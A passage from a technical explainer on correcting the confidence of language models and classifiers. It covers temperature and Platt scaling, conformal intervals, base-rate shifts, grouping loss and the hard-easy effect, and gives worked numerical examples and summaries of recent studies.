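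The restored coverage supports the conclusion that the correction works on new questions from the same dataset when the model and effort level stay the same. Hobor and colleagues interpret it as confirmation that the overconfidence is systematic, but conformal prediction would reach about 95% coverage with any score here, because a random split makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable.

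### Using one model's factor on another

Claude Opus 4.5 had a raw coverage of 42.6%, compared with 9.5% for Haiku 4.5. To roughly estimate how much each model's intervals need to widen, assume that its errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation proportional to the stated width. A correct 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. An interval with 42.6% coverage extends only 0.56, so Opus's intervals would have to grow by a factor of 1.96 / 0.56 = 3.5. Haiku's intervals extend 0.12 standard deviations, so their factor would be about 16.

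The table adds GPT-5.2, whose raw coverage was 20.0%.

| Model | Raw coverage of 95% intervals | Factor needed if errors are normal | Coverage with Opus's factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.6% | 3.5 | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0% | 7.7 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.5% | 16 | 32% |

If a developer fitted the factor on Opus and then switched to Haiku, the "95%" intervals would miss the true value two times out of three. Haiku's factor applied to Opus would produce intervals that almost always contain the true value but are nearly five times wider than necessary. These figures assume normally distributed errors. Real errors may include more extreme misses, and the ratio of error to stated width varies between questions, so the factors needed in practice could be considerably larger.

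### The factor also depends on the target and the question

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. They mainly tested small models that are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, the models' 99% confidence intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

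Asking for more certainty barely changed the coverage. For GPT-4o mini, it was 63% at a stated level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If errors were normal on this scale, the intervals would have to be widened by a factor of about 1.8 to reach 90% coverage and about 2.8 to reach 99%. A factor fitted for one level would therefore fail at another. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models work from only part of the range of plausible answers, without its tails. Even an interval spanning that whole part couldn't cover more than the part does, whatever confidence level the user requests. This would explain why coverage stays flat, but other explanations are possible.

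Their conformal correction extended both ends of each interval by a constant, measured in powers of ten. They fitted it on 500 questions and tested it on another 500, where coverage came close to every target. They also measured the Winkler score, which adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. At the 99% level, the penalty is 200 times the distance of the miss. Averaged over three models, the score at that level fell from 293 to 119, because having fewer misses lowered it far more than the extra width raised it.

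Newer models do better on QuantSightBench, a set of 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities in the news. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave eleven models a search tool for older news articles and asked for 90% intervals. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three models tested at several confidence levels widened their intervals when asked for more certainty, but not by enough.

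The shortfall varied with the size of the quantity. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' intervals covered more than 80%. Above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half. Under the same assumption of normal errors, intervals with 80% coverage would need widening by a factor of 1.3, those with 65% by 1.8, and those with 50% by 2.4. A single factor fitted on the whole set would make intervals for small quantities too wide and leave those for large quantities too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko tested no correction, so this is only an estimate.

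Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both this study and the one by Hobor and colleagues, so the two tasks can be roughly compared. On QuantSightBench, with background information but no search tool, its 90% intervals covered 65–73% of the answers, depending on reasoning effort. That implies a widening factor of 1.5 to 1.7, less than half the 3.5 estimated for the population statistics. The target levels differ, but the factor would be the same at both if errors were normal and a single factor described the model's overconfidence.

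### When calibration cases don't resemble later ones

Widening intervals by a fixed factor can look effective in a small test. In *TEMPER*, Vercellino (2026) tested a forecasting model on three artificial time series and compared corrections on the last two of eight forecast dates. The original 90% intervals covered 54% of these cases. Multiplying the widths by 1.5 raised coverage to 79%, and doubling them raised it to 92%. Doubling also gave the best balance between width and misses.

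The 92% coverage represents 22 of only 24 cases. Even if the cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage would run from about 73% to 99%, and they were not, because each series and date contributed forecasts at four horizons. The factor of 2 was also one of two values Vercellino tried, and did not come from the earlier data.

The earlier data would probably have suggested a smaller factor. The original intervals covered 69% of all 96 forecasts, which implies 74% for the 72 forecasts from the first six dates. With normal errors, correcting 74% coverage would take a factor of about 1.5, which gave only 79% coverage on the later dates. A conformal factor fitted for each horizon did better, covering 23 of the 24 cases. But each fit had only 18 calibration forecasts, so the largest error set the factor, and the intervals became 2.8 times as wide on average.

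How developers divide their data can also make a correction look safer than it is. In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) built a system that predicts how fast a language model will run on a given set of processors. They grouped several hundred test runs into workloads by model, context length, number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. They wanted 80% intervals for workloads new to the system.

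Intervals calibrated on randomly selected runs had only 64–69% coverage on unseen workloads. A random split puts runs from the same workload into both the training and calibration data, so the system predicts the calibration runs unusually well and the correction is too small for a new workload. The calibration runs may be exchangeable with other runs of the same workloads, but not with runs of a new one.

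Calibrating on workloads left out of training raised coverage to 80–81%. This increase is partly by construction, because Balamurugan and Bush measured coverage on the same errors they used to set the correction. They therefore repeated the test, setting the correction on some workloads and measuring coverage on others. Coverage was 66–73% with random calibration and 80–84% with calibration on left-out workloads, which made the intervals 1.34 to 1.51 times as wide. These figures are uncertain because there were only 56 to 98 workloads.

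Leaving out whole workloads helps the intervals cover new workloads of a familiar kind. The intervals still missed all five cases outside the measured range, which involved a new model family, longer contexts or more simultaneous requests. In one case, the system predicted 8,669 to 17,815 tokens per second, but the actual speed was 24,167. A separate check, which compares each request with the range of the training data, flagged all five as unreliable.

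## When is one correction factor enough?

A single correction factor can fail in the setting where developers fitted it, because no one factor corrects all the errors there. It can also work well in that setting but fail in another that needs a different factor. Each failure occurs under an exact condition, and simple arithmetic shows how large the resulting errors can be.

### When one temperature is exact

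Temperature scaling gives the right probability at every score when the true log-odds are a constant multiple κ of the stated log-odds. The temperature needed is T = 1/κ. If κ = 0.5, for example, a model is right 75% of the time when it states 0.9 and 91% of the time when it states 0.99, and a temperature of 2 corrects both.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives κ for a simple version of the normal-distribution case described under Platt scaling. The two classes are equally common, and their log-odds have means m and −m and the same variance v. This gives κ = 2m/v. If m is 2 and v is 4, κ is 1 and the model is calibrated. If noisier inputs double the variance to 8, κ falls to 0.5 and the right temperature is 2. Halving m to 1 while v stays at 4 has the same effect.

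Bahi also proves that giving each case its own temperature can improve on a single shared one only if κ differs between cases. Another of his results is that, if κ is left uncorrected, the ECE is at most |κ − 1|/4 times the average absolute log-odds. If κ is 0.8 and that average is 2, the ECE cannot exceed 0.10.

The simple case relies on symmetry between the two classes. If one class is more common, or the two means are not equally far from zero, the exact correction usually needs a constant as well as a factor, which makes it Platt scaling. If the variances differ, Platt scaling isn't exact either. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact correction then includes the square of the log-odds.

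Suppose harmful and harmless messages are equally common. A filter's log-odds average 2 for harmful messages, with a standard deviation of 2, and −2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A score of −6 is four standard deviations from both means, but the harmful curve is twice as wide and so half as high there. The chance of harm is therefore one in three, while the filter's estimate is 0.25%. Scores this low are rare, but they make an exact correction impossible with any increasing function, because the chance of harm is only about 3% at a score of −3.3 and rises as the score falls further.

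Real scores seldom meet any of these conditions exactly, but temperature scaling often helps anyway. Mattei and Loureiro call the question of why it performs so well "wide open". On the 65 multiclass tabular datasets that Berta and colleagues used, however, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no correction.

### When a fitted correction carries over

A correction that uses only the score still works in the target setting if answers with each score that occurs there are as likely to be correct as they were in the original setting. The average score can change. For example, if answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time in both settings, the correction for them still holds even if the target has twice as many.

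A correction that matches the true probability at each score keeps working as long as the model's accuracy at each score stays the same. A single temperature that is a compromise between scores works only if the mix of scores also stays stable. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 0.99 and 75% of the time when it states 0.80. Correcting these scores separately would take temperatures of 3.3 and 1.3. Fitting one temperature on an even mix gives about 2.8, which turns 0.99 into 0.84 and 0.80 into 0.62. If all later answers have a stated confidence of 0.80, their corrected confidence is 13 points too low, even though the model's accuracy at each score has not changed. With enough data, isotonic regression would learn the correct value for each score, and its correction would carry over to the new mix.

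One temperature can also be enough for the target data even when the one fitted on the source data is wrong. Bahi tested this on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using information about their neighbours, by adding noise to the inputs of five real graphs. A temperature fitted with labels from the noisy graphs reduced ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024 on all five. The temperature fitted before the noise was added reduced ECE on four graphs, in one case only from 0.085 to 0.075, and raised it from 0.145 to 0.206 on the fifth. The noise had the same relative strength throughout each graph, and this kind of shift favours a single factor.

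### When only the base rate changes

Under label shift, the exact correction is a constant added to the log-odds. Bayes' rule says that the odds of harm given a score equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often harmful cases get that score than harmless ones do. If the scores typical of each class are unchanged, so is the likelihood ratio, and only the base-rate odds need replacing. With π for the base rate:

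new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_target / (1 − π_target)) − ln(π_source / (1 − π_source))

Suppose developers calibrated a detector on an even mix of harmful and harmless messages, and it gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful. In use, one message in 10,000 is harmful. The old log-odds are 2.20, the source term is 0 and the target term is −9.21. These sum to −7.01, or a probability of 0.09%.

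Counting cases, as in the pneumonia example, gives the same answer. A score of 0.9 on the even mix means that harmful messages get this score nine times as often as harmless ones. If 9% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones get it, then 100 million messages in use will include about 900 harmful ones and a million harmless ones with that score.

A message would need a score of 0.9999 on the even mix to have a 50% chance of being harmful at this base rate. Developers can rarely verify such a score, because only one in 10,000 calibration cases with that score would be harmless.

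The formula assumes that the old probability was calibrated in the source, so any temperature scaling has to be applied before the constant is added. Suppose the detector's raw output is 0.988 and T = 2 correctly lowers it to 0.9. Adding the constant afterwards gives 0.09%. Adding it before dividing the logit by 2 gives 8.3%, about 90 times the correct value.

Adjusting the constant works with other corrections too. In Berta and colleagues' formula for normally distributed scores, the base rates appear only in the constant term, even when the exact correction includes squared terms. With several classes, the equivalent step is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the products to sum to 1.

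The assumption about typical scores is hard to meet because developers often choose harmless test messages that resemble harmful ones, since those cases are informative. If ordinary harmless messages get the score of 0.9 only a tenth as often as these lookalikes, the likelihood ratio is 90 instead of 9 and the chance of harm is 0.9%, ten times the formula's answer. The formula also needs the target base rate, which developers may have to estimate without labels.

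### Easy and hard cases with the same score

A more common problem, as in the arithmetic and geometry example, is that the mix of cases changes and the score does not distinguish between them. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.90 on every question but is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.20, those of 0.95 are 2.94 and those of 0.60 are 0.41. Calibrating the easy questions therefore requires T = 2.20 / 2.94 = 0.75, which raises confidence, while calibrating the hard ones requires T = 2.20 / 0.41 = 5.4, which lowers it sharply.

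On an even mix of easy and hard questions, accuracy is 0.775. Fitting one temperature gives T = 1.78, which sets the confidence of every answer to 0.775. This matches overall accuracy, so signed overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But confidence is still 0.175 too low on easy questions and 0.175 too high on hard ones.

If hard questions later make up 80% of the total and the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. Confidence stays at 0.775, so the pooled error becomes 0.105.

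| Share of hard questions | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy at T = 1.78 | T that would remove the pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | −0.175 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.880 | −0.105 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.775 | 0 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 0.670 | +0.105 | 3.10 |
| 100% | 0.600 | +0.175 | 5.42 |

For two groups, the general formula is:

pooled error = (hard share in target − hard share in source) × (easy accuracy − hard accuracy)

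Here that is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105. For any number of groups, let a_k be the accuracy of group k at a given score, w_k its share of the source cases with that score, and v_k its share of the target cases with it. A correction that is perfect in the source outputs the sum of w_k a_k, so its error in the target is:

pooled error at that score = Σ (w_k − v_k) a_k

The error is zero if the shares stay the same or if all groups are equally accurate at that score. With three or more groups, it can also be zero by coincidence. If accuracy within a group also changes, from a_k to b_k, the formula gains a second term, Σ v_k (a_k − b_k). Suppose accuracy on hard questions drops to 0.50 as their share rises to 80%. The change in shares still contributes 0.105, and the drop in accuracy adds 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, for a total error of 0.185.

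Refitting the temperature on the new mix removes the pooled error but not the errors within each group. At T = 3.10, confidence is 0.67 on every question, which is 0.28 too low for easy questions and 0.07 too high for hard ones. Isotonic regression would do no better, because it also uses only the score.

A correct average is also weak evidence because some temperature can always produce it. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) proves this for two classes. For any chosen value between 0 and 0.5, exactly one temperature brings a fixed classifier's average stated chance of error to that value, without changing any decisions. So a developer can always match average confidence to an accuracy between 50% and 100%, however badly the individual scores are distorted. The usual fit by log loss has a similar limitation because it also matches two averages. Mattei and Loureiro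 show that at the fitted temperature, the log loss expected from the model's own probabilities equals the observed log loss.

### Grouping loss

The error that remains in the example is called grouping loss. It comes from cases that share a score but have different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. The cancer rate could be 100% in one half of the group and only 20% in the other.

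Let S be the score, C the true frequency among cases with that score, and Q the true probability given everything in the input. The expected Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

These are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which even a perfect forecaster has. The last two make up the refinement loss described earlier. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true probability among cases to which the model gives the same score.

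If difficulty is the only relevant difference between questions, the even mix gives these values:

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction (0.90) | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.190 |
| After T = 1.78 (0.775) | 0 | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.174 |
| Separate temperatures (0.95 and 0.60) | 0 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

The single temperature achieves only a third of the possible improvement. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this limit is general, because any correction that keeps different scores distinct leaves the grouping loss unchanged. A correction that merges scores, as isotonic regression does, can increase the grouping loss if the merged scores had different true frequencies.

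Grouping loss is hard to measure because Q is unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort cases into bins by score, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the network's internal representation of the input. They then compare accuracy between regions on separate data and subtract the variation that sampling noise and binning would produce. The estimate leaves out differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger.

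They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss of a network called ConvNeXt Tiny from 0.017 to 0.000. The bound on its grouping loss was 0.036 before and 0.039 after, slightly more than in the worked example. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the bound was 0.002 for the same network and about zero for most other networks. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same contrast, with a bound of 0.000 on topics from its training and 0.015 on new ones. A developer who checks for grouping loss only on familiar inputs may therefore miss a serious problem on unfamiliar ones.

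Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a similar pattern in older language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. The reliability diagram for all answers was close to the diagonal, but calibration differed by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated bound on grouping loss was only 0.002, so a small average doesn't rule out large errors for some groups. Recalibrating each group separately improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss, but that requires knowing which group a question belongs to.

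How much grouping loss matters depends on the decision. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $5, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%. In the even mix of easy and hard questions:

- At the original confidence of 0.90, nobody checks anything, and errors cost $1.13 per answer.
- At the corrected confidence of 0.775, someone checks everything, at $1.00 per answer.
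- With the true probabilities, someone checks only the hard questions, and the average cost is $0.63.

Recalibration saves about 13 cents of an avoidable 50. If a wrong answer cost only $2, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeded 50%. Neither group is that unreliable, so the grouping loss would cost nothing. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact expression for the cost of miscalibration and bounds on the cost that remains after recalibration. Developers can estimate both to tell whether recalibration would be enough or the model needs further training.

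### Overlapping classes

A single temperature can fail even more badly when there are many classes. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider networks that fit every training example with high confidence and whose outputs change little around each example. Some inputs are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, so each should get a probability of 0.5. The network instead gives the highest logit to the class of a nearby training example, and gives the other plausible class about the same logit as each unrelated class.

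In an example with 1,000 classes, a model gives equal logits to all but its favoured class. Some inputs are ambiguous, with two plausible classes that should each get a probability of 0.5. The temperature that minimises log loss on these inputs gives the favoured class 0.5 but splits the rest evenly among the other 999, so the second plausible class gets only 0.0005. The average log loss is 4.15, compared with 0.69 for the correct probabilities and 6.91 for a uniform guess. The same temperature also lowers confidence on unambiguous inputs, where the favoured class is nearly always right.

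Chidambaram and Ge prove that this kind of error persists even if the developer chooses T with full knowledge of the true probabilities. The error grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes, like that of a uniform guess, and in that sense temperature scaling becomes "no better than random". The theorem concerns the whole list of probabilities. In the example, the top answer's probability of 0.5 is correct on the ambiguous inputs, so the error there harms uses that need the other probabilities, such as conformal prediction sets.

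Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are much weaker evidence than their theorem. In a test with two classes, ECE after temperature scaling rose from 0.04 to 0.47 as the overlap grew, and the log loss reached 4.30. But a very high temperature gives any two-class model a log loss of about 0.69, so the fitted temperatures were far from the best ones. The cause may have been a convergence fault in the original implementation of temperature scaling, which Chidambaram and Ge followed. Berta and colleagues later found the fault, and the implementation's developers have since fixed it.

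Chidambaram and Ge propose changing the training with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of examples with correspondingly blended labels. This discourages predictions made with certainty between training points. They prove that, under further assumptions about the data, a version of Mixup keeps the error bounded regardless of the number of classes. Because the temperatures were poorly fitted, their experiments can't show how much Mixup improves on temperature scaling in practice.

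## Why does the needed correction vary by input and task difficulty?

As questions get harder, a model's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence. The model is then overconfident on hard questions and may be underconfident on easy ones, so a correction that lowers confidence enough for hard questions can lower it too far for easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported it in people in 1977, and Michael and colleagues found it in language models.

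### Noisy confidence and regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, which is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the model's imperfect estimate of how hard a question is. Confidence therefore stays closer to its average than accuracy does.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance on each hard one, with equal numbers of both. It correctly classifies questions as easy or hard three times out of four. It then gets 80% of the questions it classifies as easy right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5), and 60% of those it classifies as hard. If it states these probabilities as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But its average confidence is 75% on the questions that are actually easy, 15 points too low, and 65% on those that are actually hard, 15 points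 too high.

So a model can show a hard-easy effect and still be calibrated overall, as in this example. A global correction would not help here because the errors within each group are grouping loss, which only better information about difficulty would reduce.

Recalibration works better when confidence reliably follows difficulty but changes too little with it. Platt scaling with a slope above 1 can then spread the scores out and remove much of the difference in needed correction between easy and hard tasks.

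### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study. Their question sets included true-or-false trivia, multiple-choice science questions, reading comprehension from the SAT, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school test. In a fifth set, models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them fabricated. In the sixth, LifeEval, they predicted lifespans.

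Weighted by the number of questions, the results for individual sets imply average confidence of about 81% and accuracy of about 72%. Both are lower than the 88% and 79% given earlier, but the gap is still 9 points. That average gap includes much larger errors in both directions, as results for two OpenAI models show. The table gives overconfidence in percentage points.

| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o overconfidence | o3 accuracy | o3 overconfidence |
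|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 97% | −5 | 98% | −15 |
| Reading comprehension | 93% | −14 | 98% | −22 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | +8 | 86% | −3 |
| Lifespans (LifeEval) | 55% | +5 | 54% | 0 |
| Supplied answers | 52% | +24 | 52% | +2 |
| Logic puzzles | 36% | +50 | 97% | −15 |

For the supplied answers, "accuracy" is just the share that were true, so it is the same for every model.

GPT-4o's average confidence was higher on the logic puzzles (86%) than on reading comprehension (79%), although its accuracy on the puzzles was 57 points lower. If these averages were single scores, no increasing function could correct both. The puzzles were hard for some models but easy for o3, which was underconfident on them, so a developer cannot label a question "hard" once and reuse that label for every model.

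These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, and the logic set had only 86 usable questions. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the error is due to difficulty.

### LifeEval: one task at different difficulties

LifeEval keeps the task the same and changes how precise the answer must be. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

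Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US Social Security life tables. For a guess k and a radius r, it is:

true probability = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from the given age to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. This measure does not depend on anyone's opinion of what is hard or on which questions a model got wrong.

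With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. Every prompt includes the radius, so hidden difficulty can't explain the whole effect.

The study compared five models that it classed as reasoning models with six that it classed as chat models:

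| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Difficulty slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, both close to the maximum of 56.8%, but the groups differed in how they judged those guesses. The difficulty slope is the rise in overconfidence for each one-point rise in difficulty. If guesses are near the best possible, a slope of 0.168 means that confidence falls by about 0.83 points for each one-point fall in the achievable probability. The chat models' confidence falls by only 0.27 points. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

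Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in true probability that a global straight-line correction of confidence could capture, roughly 88% for the reasoning models and 23% for the chat models. No rule based on stated confidence alone could help Haiku much.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and developer. The categories are also imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash is classed as a chat model, but its slope was 0.192 and it solved 97% of the logic puzzles, compared with 29–38% for the other chat models. Without it, the average slope for chat models is 0.84.

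Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers for this and found strong evidence of it in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On answers with no such evidence, the average slopes were 0.197 and 0.728, but three of the reasoning models had at most 45 of these answers each. Better evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which showed almost no strong signs of memorization. Their slopes on the remaining 692 and 483 answers were 0.177 and 0.264.

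A correction fitted to LifeEval could still be harmful elsewhere. If we treat the averages at the two extreme radii as single scores, Platt scaling with a slope of 2.26 and a constant of −0.76 would correct both exactly. The same formula would raise GPT-4o's confidence on the logic puzzles from 86% to 96%, even though its accuracy was 36%.

### Standard and hard tasks

A broader comparison suggests that larger models also have this problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and translation. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of language-model tests, and the hard ones came from more demanding benchmarks. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

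The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on standard tasks as models got larger, but remained large on hard tasks even for the biggest models. These gaps are less exact than LifeEval's, because the researchers had to convert ratings into probabilities and the two sets contain different tasks.

The models also rated six other aspects of their work, including how much effort the task took. Effort ratings were closer to actual accuracy than confidence ratings, especially on hard tasks. Adding effort to a statistical model that already used confidence improved its predictions of failure. Two answers with the same confidence can have different effort ratings, so a correction that uses both can separate some hard questions from easy ones. But for tasks that mainly required recall, confidence or self-rated ability was more often the best predictor.

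### When people disagree about the answer

Some inputs are hard because people disagree about the right label. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that one sentence implies another, and 40 say it does not. If the dataset records only the majority view, a model that always picks the majority answer is right every time and should be almost certain. If the model's probability should instead match the split in human judgments, it should assign that answer 60%. The two targets are the same when everyone agrees, so the size of the necessary correction depends on the question.

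Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the difference on two datasets. One has about 51 judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs, and the other has 100 for each pair of sentences. He fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, using three image models and three language models.

The second temperature was higher in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. It improved the Brier score, measured against the distribution of human answers, by about 0.003 for images and 0.079 for sentences. Isotonic regression showed a similar gap.

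Disagreement may not explain all of this, because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items, and the sentence pairs with 100 judgments were unusually ambiguous. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to human distributions also gave a lower ECE against the majority labels. For DistilBERT, ECE fell from 0.241 to 0.041 on one set. The ordinary temperature was therefore wrong for these items even when measured against majority labels, which suggests that the difficulty changed as well as the target. The models had at most 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

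Fitting a temperature to the distribution of human labels does not require collecting 100 judgments per item, which is expensive. Log loss is linear in the labels, so one label from a randomly chosen person gives the same expected loss as the full distribution. Replacing a split vote with the most common answer biases the fit. With a fixed budget, a developer could label more items once each and keep the minority answers.

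### Temperatures that depend on confidence or on the input

The smallest step beyond a single temperature is to vary it with the model's confidence. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, do this with two parameters:

1. Sort the model's confidences on the held-out cases.
2. For each case, find q, the share of held-out confidences that are no higher than its own.
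3. Set its temperature to T = a(1 − q) + b, where a and b are positive.
4. Choose the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the held-out cases.
5. For a new case, find q from the same sorted list and divide the logits by T.

With a = 2 and b = 1, a case at the 10th percentile of confidence gets a temperature of 2.8, and one at the 90th percentile gets 1.2.

Input-dependent methods set a temperature for each case, typically with a small additional network that takes the logits or the main network's internal features as input. Developers train this network on held-out labels, again by minimizing log loss. Chakraborty and colleagues included one feature-based method, Group Calibration, in their comparison. The table gives the average ECE over five image models, in percentage points.

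| Correction | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.57 | 3.36 |
| One temperature | 5.96 | 2.25 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.02 | 2.23 |
| Group Calibration | 3.64 | 2.13 |
| Temperature by confidence quantile | 2.23 | 1.65 |

The gains over a single temperature may be overstated, because the baseline here looks weak. Guo and colleagues reduced ECE to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 with one temperature, although they used a different network.

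The quantile method was much better than a single temperature on severely corrupted images. For one network, its ECE was 9.9%, compared with 29.3% for the single temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the stability of rankings when image quality changes. But the method's last step compares new cases with the original held-out list, so the temperature is a fixed function of confidence. If corruption lowers every confidence, it also raises every temperature. That may well help calibration, but it differs from the invariance they describe.

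For the same reason, the method is still a global correction. It can fix a distortion that differs between high and low confidence, but it cannot distinguish a hard question from an easy one when both have the same score.

An input-dependent temperature can correct different inputs by different amounts, but it needs more labels. If each of ten groups had its own temperature, matching the precision of a single temperature fitted on 100 labeled answers would take about 1,000 labels. A network can reduce this number by sharing information between similar inputs, but nothing constrains its temperatures on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Extra flexibility did not help the quantile method. When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced its straight line with a line made of ten segments, ECE barely changed on clean images, from 2.26% to 2.25%, and rose from 9.9% to 10.6% on corrupted ones.

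### Offsets for known groups

If developers know which groups matter, they can add a constant for each group to a shared Platt formula. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, does this for a system that forecasts events such as elections and changes in economic data. The questions come from nine sources, and the system tended to be overconfident on some and underconfident on others. For source k, the formula is:

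g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b + δₖ)))

As before, z is the log-odds of the score. Each source k has its own offset δₖ, while a and b are shared across sources. The fit minimizes log loss plus λ Σ δₖ², a penalty that pulls the offsets towards zero. This shrinkage prevents a few unusual outcomes from producing a large correction.

Suppose the shared formula leaves scores unchanged, and a group's answers all have a stated confidence of 0.8 but only 60% of them are right. If λ = 1 and the log loss is summed over cases, ten labelled answers lower the group's confidence to 0.70, and a hundred lower it to 0.62. With no labels, the offset is zero and the confidence stays at 0.8.

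Murphy's measured gains were small. He reports them on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the system had access to crowd forecasts and 1.48 when it did not. Source offsets raised these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. Near an index of 70, the extra improvement from the offsets lowers the Brier score by only about 0.002. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from calibration. The tests may also overstate the gains, because the calibration data could include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

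Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, apply shrinkage to a related problem, combining language models' forecasts with those of markets, crowds or statistical models. They fit one set of weights to all questions and another to each source, then give the source's own weights a share of n / (n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions. That share is one sixth for a source with 10 resolved questions and half for a source with 50.

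On 4,974 questions from nine sources, source-specific weights lowered the Brier score from 0.0743 to 0.0732. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.0003 to 0.0019. This suggests that adjusting for known groups can help modestly when some groups have little data, although this method adjusts the weights of several forecasts, not one model's confidence.

### Multicalibration

Real inputs belong to many groups at once. A question can be about medicine, contain a calculation and come from a non-native speaker, and separate corrections for these groups could conflict. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires one set of probabilities to be calibrated within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. Formally, for every group G and every probability v that the predictor f gives there:

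P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X in G) = v

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use a greedy algorithm that works on labelled calibration data:

1. Sort the scores into a limited number of values.
2. For every combination of a group and a score v, find u, the share of those cases with a positive label.
3. Multiply (v − u)² by the combination's share of all cases.
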